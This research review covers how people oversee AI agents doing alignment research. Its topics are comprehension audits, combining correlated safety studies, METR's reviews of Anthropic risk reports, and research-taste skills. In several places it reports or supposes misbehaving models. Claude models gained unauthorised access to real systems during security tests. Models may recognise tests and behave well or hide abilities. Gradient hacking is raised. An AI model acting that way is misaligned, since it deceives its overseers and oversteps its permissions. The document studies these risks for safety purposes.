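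Even if all 17 audits end in a pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 90 passes, the upper limit is about 3%. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure they encounter. If they spotted only half, a company with a 25% failure rate would need 35 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance of catching at least one.

Random audits are also a poor way to find a single dangerous contribution. If there is one among 1,000, 17 audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some contributions for their importance or for signs that nobody has looked at them closely. They would still choose others at random so that the company can track its failure rate over time.

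### Signs that people are reading less closely

AI companies don't publish data on how well their staff understand what agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code per quarter. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

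The total number of comments may not have fallen, because nearly three times as much code with somewhat less than half as many comments per line comes to about as many comments as before. This calculation is rough, since the two figures cover different groups of contributors. But it is consistent with people having a fixed amount of attention for review and now spreading it over much more code.

The share of pull requests that got any human review changed less. It stayed around 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI. For those with a trace of AI, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The biggest drop was among accounts that submit huge numbers of changes, mostly through automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than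 30% by 2026. In repositories active throughout the period, the 2026 share was about 40%, so part of the drop came from newer projects.

Review comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. AI-written code may be longer without being harder to understand, the line counts include auto-generated files, and reviewers may leave minor points to AI tools. Public projects also differ from AI companies' private work. The data make it plausible that reviewers are overloaded, but they can't show how much reviewers understand.

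### Costs and objections

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two full-time outside auditors would carry out 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 10%. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That is roughly 45 auditor-hours per audit. At the same rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take around 4,100 hours, or about two people for a year.

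This is cheap for a company that spends billions on AI development. The larger burden is probably the time staff would need to understand work they would otherwise have approved unread. In terms of Amdahl's law, audits that work as intended would increase h, so a company that adopted them would be accepting a lower limit on its speed. A company that feared falling behind its competitors might weaken the standard or drop the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues accept that this could happen and think the best protection is rules that bind all the leading companies.

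Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate. They argue that even if AI reviewers keep improving, they shouldn't replace human understanding of the work until someone does. This argument is reasonable for a change to a frontier model's training but less convincing for a throwaway script. The proposal allows for this by letting auditors concentrate on important contributions.

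Audits could also make scapegoats of engineers who are formally responsible for systems they had no real chance of understanding. The ban on individual penalties should help, but an engineer whose failed audit delays a major release may still worry about being blamed.

The auditors' independence is a problem too. Few organisations have the expertise, there are only a few leading AI companies to audit, and those companies mostly grant access voluntarily, so an auditor who reports too many failures might not be invited back. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand.

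Comprehension audits also have no track record, and even a pilot might not settle whether they work. If the auditors found almost no gaps, either the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at detecting gaps, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't show which. One test would be to have a few contributions presented by people who had no part in them and had only read the agents' summaries. If the auditors passed those people too, a pass would be weak evidence that the staff understood their work.

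## Combining many results into one safety judgement

Even if every experiment is correct and somebody understands each one, a research director can still combine the results into an overall safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues treat this assessment as the probability that the next model isn't scheming, given all the evidence. It can take the form of a structured argument, a risk report or one person's opinion. It should be calibrated, so that if assessors give many models a 2% risk, about 2% of those models turn out to be unsafe. Nobody can check calibration directly for frontier models, because it would take hundreds of assessments and some of the failures could be catastrophic.

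### Ten favourable studies

Suppose a director starts with a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Ten studies then all favour safety. Each would do so with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.45 if it isn't. A favourable result is therefore half as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so it halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds halve ten times:

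odds = 0.25 × (0.45 / 0.9)^10 = 0.25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00024

That is a risk of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model behaves well whenever someone is testing it, so each study favours safety with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. The chances of ten favourable results are then:

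if the model is safe: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

if the model is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.45^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0349 = 0.0352

The second figure is about a tenth of the first, so the odds fall only from 0.25 to about 0.025. The risk is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before.

Nearly all of the 0.0352 comes from the case where the assumption is false, since an unsafe model would almost never pass ten tests that worked. The final risk therefore depends almost entirely on the director's 10% chance that the assumption is false, which none of the ten studies measured. If the director had put that chance at 1%, the risk would be about 0.3%, and at 30% it would be about 7%.

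More studies of the same kind hardly help, but other kinds of evidence do:

| Evidence, all of it favourable | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- |
| Ten independent studies | 0.02% |
| Ten studies that share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 2.5% |
| A hundred such studies | 2.4% |
| Ten such studies, plus one equally strong study that doesn't need the assumption | 1.2% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption (10% chance of being false, independently) | 0.4% |
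| Ten studies that share an assumption, after a separate test cuts the chance that it is false to 1% | 0.3% |

The difference between 0.02% and 2.5% matters more if companies repeat the process. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, each model that passes helps assess its successor. If the risks are independent, a 2.5% risk per generation adds up to about 22% over ten generations, while a 0.02% risk adds up to about 0.2%.

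### Where the shared errors come from

Some shared errors come from the agents. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and if they were trained with the same reward model, they inherit its biases. In Anthropic's August study, for example, the research agents and their monitors all ran on the same model, so they may have shared its blind spots.

Human reviewers share biases too. If everyone in a field finds a theory of model behaviour natural, ten reviewers from that field won't provide ten independent checks on it.

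Studies by different people or agents can also share assumptions, methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the characters a model has learned to imitate. Each paper might be right about what follows from the theory, but if the theory is wrong, all ten stop being good evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and they shared a fault. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet. Anyone who treated each test as separate evidence that testing was contained would have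 counted the same mistake many times.

The search for such incidents also had a common weakness. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, and the fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The new scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

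This is fairly reassuring, partly because the first stage was much broader than the original search. But four known incidents are a small test. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known ones may have been easier to find than the rest.

### What a director can do about it

A simple start is a table with a row for each study, recording which model did the work, which model graded it, which tests the study used, who reviewed it, and what has to be true for the result to apply to the new model. An assumption that appears in most rows probably deserves its own study. Bowkis and colleagues mention a more formal tool from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how uncertain claims depend on one another, with probabilities attached.

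Such a map can contain only connections that somebody has thought of. Comparing studies two at a time isn't enough either, because a group can be dependent even if no pair in it is. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and a third is placed heads up only if they match. Any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the third. Checking every group would take many more comparisons, since ten studies form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

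A safety judgement that combines many studies can go out of date suddenly. Many of the studies might assume that a model can't do gradient hacking, which means deliberately acting in training to influence how training changes it. If the next model learns to do this, all those studies stop being valid at once, including ones that were sound for the previous model.

The director can then commission work that would fail for different reasons, for example by having another company's model repeat the central experiments or asking people who haven't seen the original test to write a new one. A second AI reviewer from the same family is a poor choice, especially since Kim and colleagues found that even different AI models repeated each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. Methods that look very different can still share an assumption. Measurements of a model's internal activity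 seem independent of its answers, for instance, but if researchers take them during tests the model recognises, they may learn little about what happens elsewhere.

Another option is to rely on a few decisive studies. Five papers have far fewer possible connections than 500, and people can read all five properly. But choosing them is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the most important papers, the director no longer has to combine hundreds of related results but has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

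One suggested alternative, called compactification, has an agent regularly produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy is the score. People would have much less to read and could check it more carefully. However, the score rewards agreement with the original research. If 500 papers share a false assumption, new studies that repeat it should predict their conclusions very well, so a director would still need some evidence from outside the collection.

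Finally, the director can list what nobody has measured, preferably with a rough probability for each gap. A warning such as "the model may recognise our tests" is easy to ignore, but a director who puts the chance at 10% has to include it in the final figure. In the example, it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Although the 10% is a guess, leaving it out would treat the chance as zero.

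### Why splitting up the judgement doesn't solve this

Researchers have proposed several ways for people to supervise work that is too hard to judge as a whole, most of which split the work into easier parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until the disagreement comes down to one step that a person can judge. This suits a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step holds and one bad step is enough to reject the argument.

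A safety assessment combines probabilities instead. Suppose ten people each judge one of the ten studies, and each correctly allows for the 10% chance that the assumption is false. An unsafe model then passes any single study with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.495, so each favourable result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.55 instead of 0.5. Each judgement is correct on its own, but combining them as if they were independent gives 0.25 × 0.55^10, a risk of about 0.06%, which is still about 40 times too low.

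Judgements about individual studies don't show how the studies fail together, which the overall safety judgement must account for. A protocol could include a question about shared assumptions, but answering it well requires much the same overview that splitting the task was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some of the parts are also hard to judge. A director might need to know how much an experiment on a model organism (a small model deliberately trained to misbehave) reveals about a new frontier model. Experts may disagree about this, but existing protocols generally assume one person can judge each part correctly. Structured group methods can help, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. This reduces the influence of loud or senior people, but it can't remove a bias all the experts share.

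Splitting can still be worthwhile when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It can catch a bad study, or show that most of the case depends on one disputed claim. Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often the parts are easier to judge in alignment research. They suggest measuring how well agents combine connected evidence by testing them on sets of related events with known outcomes. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

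### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

Companies already have to make these judgements with the evidence they have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

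The argument has eight main claims. One of them is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways, and its own wording shows how much it thinks each contributes:

| Source of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
| --- | --- |
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
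| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes behind the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the current models | Unlikely |

Combining two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely" judgements into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are fairly independent, but they may not be. If Anthropic's tests can't detect some kind of hidden misalignment, they would probably have missed it in earlier models too, so the same flaw would weaken the evidence in both the first and last rows.

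A model that knows it is being tested could cause this problem. METR (2026) raised this concern in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness might be more common than it believed. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, although a Claude model is not ideal for judging whether Anthropic's methods have missed something in Claude models.

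In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

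Their last criticism is the most serious for anyone combining evidence. If a method would have rated even a dangerous model "low", that rating should barely change anyone's mind. Jurkovic and colleagues could still agree with the conclusion because they had a different reason for it, the model's limited capabilities. That argument is useful because it doesn't require the model to be well aligned.

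The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on it a year earlier. The argument also isn't completely separate from the others. A model that recognised tests could behave well in the alignment tests and hide abilities in the capability tests, so one failed assumption could weaken both arguments.

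Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process. METR therefore interpreted the evidence independently, but Anthropic had selected and described all of it. Examples missing from the public version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

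Better access can remove this dependence on one document. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, though METR had engaged the misalignment reviewers before that. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data and covered the risk from AI that automates research. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

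However, more evidence didn't make the judgement straightforward. In its accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good benchmark results may only mean that training taught a model to game the benchmarks. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. Outside scientists have different incentives and backgrounds, which gives them a better chance of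 noticing an assumption that a company and its evaluator share. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. For example, METR described its methods when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a project Cotra worked on, but didn't release its prompts or code.

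## The skills the job needs and how people acquire them

A research director can follow every procedure and still miss an assumption that ten studies share. Noticing it depends on knowledge that people have usually gained over years of doing research themselves. Each task in the job draws on a somewhat different skill.

| Skill | Where the director uses it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the subject | Explaining results and combining evidence | Knowing that well-aligned models refuse in nearly the same words, which explains why a jailbreak detector failed |
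| Framing questions | Turning a worry into something researchers can measure | Narrowing "deception" to stating something the model privately knows to be false under pressure |
| Experimental scepticism | Checking a result | Trying the April agents' best method on maths and coding tasks they hadn't worked on |
| Research taste | Choosing questions and deciding which results to pursue | Picking one of twenty possible definitions of a model's "persona" |
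| Writing instructions | The brief | Warning agents that refusing everything won't raise the score |
| Allocating attention | Reviewing more work than anyone can read | Spot-checking write-ups that an AI reviewer passed |
| Knowing when to stop | Ending a run or a line of work | Stopping agents that keep resubmitting nearly identical text |

Most of these are ordinary research skills. Allocating attention used to matter mainly to people who ran large groups, because someone who could finish only a few experiments a month could attend to nearly all of them. An older career guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, distinguished research leads, who needed stronger taste and theoretical understanding, from contributors, who had to be very good at programming, much of which agents now do.

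### What research taste consists of

Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, uses "research taste" broadly in *How I Think About My Research Process*. He means the intuitions and judgement behind any open-ended research decision, such as which problem to choose, whether an odd result is worth pursuing, whether an experiment would distinguish between two hypotheses, and which finding in a messy set of results matters most. Defined this way, taste overlaps with several other skills in the table.

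Nanda divides it into four parts:

- intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a dead end;
- a conceptual framework, meaning knowledge of how models work and what the available techniques can show;
- a strategic picture of which problems matter and what people have already tried;
- conviction, or enough belief in a direction to get through early setbacks.

Suppose a model becomes more flattering after training on maths problems. Intuition makes the director curious about this. The director uses the conceptual framework to think of possible causes and experiments that could tell them apart, and the strategic picture helps them judge whether the answer would matter for other models. Conviction helps them keep going if the first experiment fails.

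Conviction can also cause trouble, since Nanda finds that people generally become confident long before their intuitions become accurate. With agents, a beginner who might once have wasted a few weeks of their own time on a bad hunch can now waste hundreds of agent-hours on it.

Nanda thinks that talent plays a role in research taste, but that people mostly learn it from examples, much as a neural network does. Learning it is hard because they get so few examples. A researcher may find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to learn whether the project was worth doing.

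A rough calculation shows how slow this is. Suppose someone can pick the better of two projects 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They would need to make about 150 independent choices, and learn how each turned out, to have an 80% chance of doing significantly better than guessing (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). Few researchers complete 150 projects in a career.

Newcomers can learn judgement from experts, but experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the final set kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Even then, their estimated agreement was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Taste is therefore partly shared, but someone who copies one mentor's preferences will pick up some that other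 good researchers would reject. The experts could also be wrong where they agree.

### How much expertise is enough

The largest study of what people bring to their work with agents is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which looks at software. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

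Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Because the rating is specific to the task, an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. A session was a "verified success" if the user achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of this, such as passing tests.

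| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Going from novice to intermediate raised verified success by about 13 percentage points, and going from intermediate to expert added at most another five. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a subject brings most of the benefit. A software background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

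There are reasons to doubt that this holds for alignment research. If it did, a director would need to understand the experiments well but wouldn't need to be among the best in the field, which would be good news for newcomers.

Measuring verified success may miss much of what experts contribute. Code can pass its tests and count as a success in the study, yet still have a flaw that only an expert would notice. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) quotes a security engineer who called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way". Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Alignment research probably has more flaws of this kind, and it has fewer tests to catch other flaws.

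The ratings could also be partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes well, the user has fewer chances to look confused, so success might raise the expertise rating. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. This makes it less likely that experts did better because they chose easier tasks, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

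The study also left out non-interactive use, which is closer to how a director works when starting a team of agents and returning two days later. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the results. The poor outcomes for novices probably carry over to alignment, but it is much less certain that the small gap between intermediates and experts does.

### Does leading people prepare someone to lead agents?

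Managers had the highest rate of verified success in the coding sessions, slightly above people in software jobs. Their skill at managing people may have helped. But explicit confirmation from the user counted as evidence of success, and managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested the connection more directly. They had 249 people lead teams of three through puzzles such as finding the cause of a machine fault. Each team member had some clues that the others lacked. The leader had to get members to share these and then estimate the probability of each of five answers. Every leader did six puzzles with human teams and six with AI agents, and half started with the agents.

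Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with agents. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Some of this could reflect skill at puzzles, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers also controlled for the leaders' own puzzle-solving and other individual skills.

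Good leaders of human and AI teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but they didn't write more words. Positive emotional language correlated with better results only in human teams.

This is good evidence that some leadership skill transfers. However, the AI agents imitated human teammates who had accurate clues and no reason to mislead the leader, so the experiment didn't test whether leaders can tell when an agent is overselling its work. The puzzles also had known answers, and the study didn't measure whether high scorers succeed as leaders at work.

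Skill at working with AI also seems to differ from skill at solving problems alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people and found that those who better understood other people's perspectives did better with AI, but not when working alone. Northeastern Global News reports that some participants began by asking the chatbot to help them answer "this question" without including the question. A research brief can fail for the same reason, when the director leaves out something that is obvious to everyone on the team but that the agent hasn't been given.

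Companies should also be careful about giving the job to whoever wants it most. *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) found that people who chose to manage did worse than those randomly assigned to manage. In the experiment with AI teams, overconfident people were somewhat keener to lead.

### Learning judgement when agents do the work

People have mostly learned to judge experiments by running them. They learned from mislabelling data, spending days on a bug, and seeing exciting results disappear when they tried a new random seed. If agents do this work, newcomers may never get the experience they need to supervise the agents.

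Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They had mixed feelings about how using Claude affected their skills. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, and one said that junior colleagues asked questions less often. Others said they were learning faster and could work in areas they would once have avoided.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on how AI assistance affects learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, code reading and concepts, which people also need when they check an agent's code.

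The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), which is large for an hour's work. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster (d = 1.11) but trailed by even more on the quiz (d = 1.7), though pilots this small often exaggerate effects.

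The largest gap was on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. The group without AI did better at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior".

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

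| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
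| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions might have learned more anyway. Still, the table suggests that a newcomer can learn from code that AI writes for them, provided they then work to understand it.

The experiment doesn't establish that AI makes people worse at research. It lasted about an hour and covered one library, and participants were told to finish as fast as they could, using a chatbot instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users have to think less about what to ask, but they didn't test this. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Usage records show what people produce with AI but not what they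 could do without it, and the results of controlled studies vary a lot with how the AI helps.

A director also doesn't need every skill that AI might weaken. Forgetting a library's syntax is probably harmless if an agent can supply it. Losing the ability to notice that an experiment tested the wrong thing would be much worse, and studies of a coding library can't measure that loss.

### Routes for newcomers

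Replicating a known result is a traditional way into the field. Google DeepMind once told applicants for engineering roles that being able to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours was a rough sign that they were ready for an interview. An agent can now do much of this work, so a finished replication is weaker evidence of the applicant's skill. Replicating a paper is still good practice, because newcomers can check their results against the published ones. They could also audit an agent's replication for the kinds of shortcuts that Yu and colleagues found.

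Predicting results before seeing them takes less work. Nanda recommends writing down what you expect and why, then working out what you missed. Agents make this much easier because they can supply hundreds of results. For example, agents in Anthropic's August study wrote papers before training. A newcomer could read 150 of them, predict which methods would score well, and check the leaderboard the same day. The predictions wouldn't be fully independent because many methods were similar, and the exercise would teach people to predict scores, not to judge which scores matter. But it would provide far more feedback than a few projects a year.

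Shen and Tamkin's results are the best argument for doing some projects by hand, even though it is slower. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. It probably makes sense for newcomers to do one complete experiment of each common type by hand, including the tedious parts, and then delegate similar ones.

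Researchers most strongly recommend learning through apprenticeship. Nanda says mentors perhaps speed up learning the most, and suggests predicting a mentor's answer before asking, then restating the mentor's reasoning in your own words to check your understanding. *A model of research skill* reports a common belief that people rarely do great research without a great researcher as their mentor, but expresses doubt that good statistics exist.

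Some evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% of fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. By the end, fellows' ratings of their own research taste, out of ten, had risen by 1.35 points, and their ratings of their breadth of knowledge had risen by 1.93. People aren't very good judges of their own taste, but the smaller gain fits Nanda's view that taste develops slowly.

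The main problem with apprenticeship is that it takes up experienced people's time, which is already scarce. Senior researchers used to get help in return, because juniors ran their experiments. If agents run them instead, a company may have to pay for mentoring as training and expect little immediate help from the juniors.

A newcomer can combine these routes. Working by hand first helps them make better-informed predictions later, and a mentor can teach them more in the same amount of time if they bring a written prediction that turned out to be wrong.

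### Testing for the skills

Current selection tests cover some of these skills. For its empirical research track, MATS uses one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and mentors may add interviews and work tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by a successful applicant, describes a taste test that presented a fictional AI scenario and asked for hypotheses and a ranking of possible follow-ups. The coding test was mostly about writing good evaluations of AI output. In the interview, the applicant presented a paper they had received the day before.

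Nanda has used a longer test. The 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, asked people to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on a research problem of their choice, and included advice on using AI. The test is closer to the real job because applicants have to choose the question and decide when to change course, but it takes a lot of time for people who may not get a place.

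It isn't clear how well any of these tests work. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's application data, found that in three cohorts a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. Everything in the applications combined explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

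In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the same analysis evaluated the taste test using results from 393 applicants. If you picked at random one applicant whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had ranked, the ranked applicant would have the higher taste score about 63% of the time. The main application score did about equally well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so using both might help. But these figures measure only how well the scores matched mentors' choices, since nobody yet had data on how the successful applicants performed.

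The test was also vulnerable to AI misuse. Reviewers flagged 24 applicants for it, and those applicants scored almost the same on average as the top group. Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem in two early pilots, where between a quarter and a third of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. Employers who want to know what applicants can do without AI will have to supervise them during the test.

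A test for research directors should probably have one part with AI and one without, since Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that these measure different abilities. In the part with AI, an employer could:

- give the candidate ten agent write-ups and time to check only two, to see which ones they choose and why;
- hide a serious omission in one of them;
- ask them to fix a brief whose score an agent could easily game;
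- show them a run whose score has stopped rising and ask whether to continue.

In the part without AI, the candidate could explain one of the write-ups and defend their decisions, much as in a comprehension audit. Because the employer would know what faults were planted, this would be easier to mark than a test of taste.

The employer would still need to find out whether the test predicts good work. This will be hard if it hires only people with high scores, because it won't see how people with lower scores do the job. This may partly explain why the coding test looked so uninformative at MATS. Hiring a few people who scored below the cut-off but looked strong in other ways would give the employer a fairer comparison.

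## How well AI chooses research directions

If research taste takes people years to acquire and employers can barely test for it, companies will be tempted to get it from AI models instead. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models can provide it. In one study, agents did about as well when they picked their own approach as when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. In another, most leading models did little better than chance at predicting which of two research proposals experts would prefer.

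These studies tested different abilities. Judging a colleague's proposal, choosing the next step in an investigation, choosing an approach to a given problem and choosing the problem itself are separate tasks. A model could be good at choosing the next experiment but bad at choosing which problem to work on.

### Judging proposals

In TASTE, the benchmark behind the coin-toss result, a model reads two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. To make these proposals, Baig and colleagues started with 93 existing ones that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each one. The team discarded weak questions and added some of its own, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question.

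Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They first scored each one alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

The raw scores were nearly useless, because researchers who hadn't talked to each other preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, researchers in different pairs agreed 49% of the time. But when a researcher still had a strong preference after the discussion, people in the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Fewer than one in five comparisons produced a preference that strong.

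Transcripts of the discussions help explain this. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A conversation is less likely to settle these disagreements.

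For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

To estimate human agreement at 77%, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone who hadn't discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. The two scores often came from different people, who may use a five-point scale differently. Agreement was 83% when a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

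Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, though both are among the strongest models on general agent tests. These scores date from August 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of Fable 5's lead may be luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best would have scored close to 60% on average. But there is some evidence of real ability. With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time.

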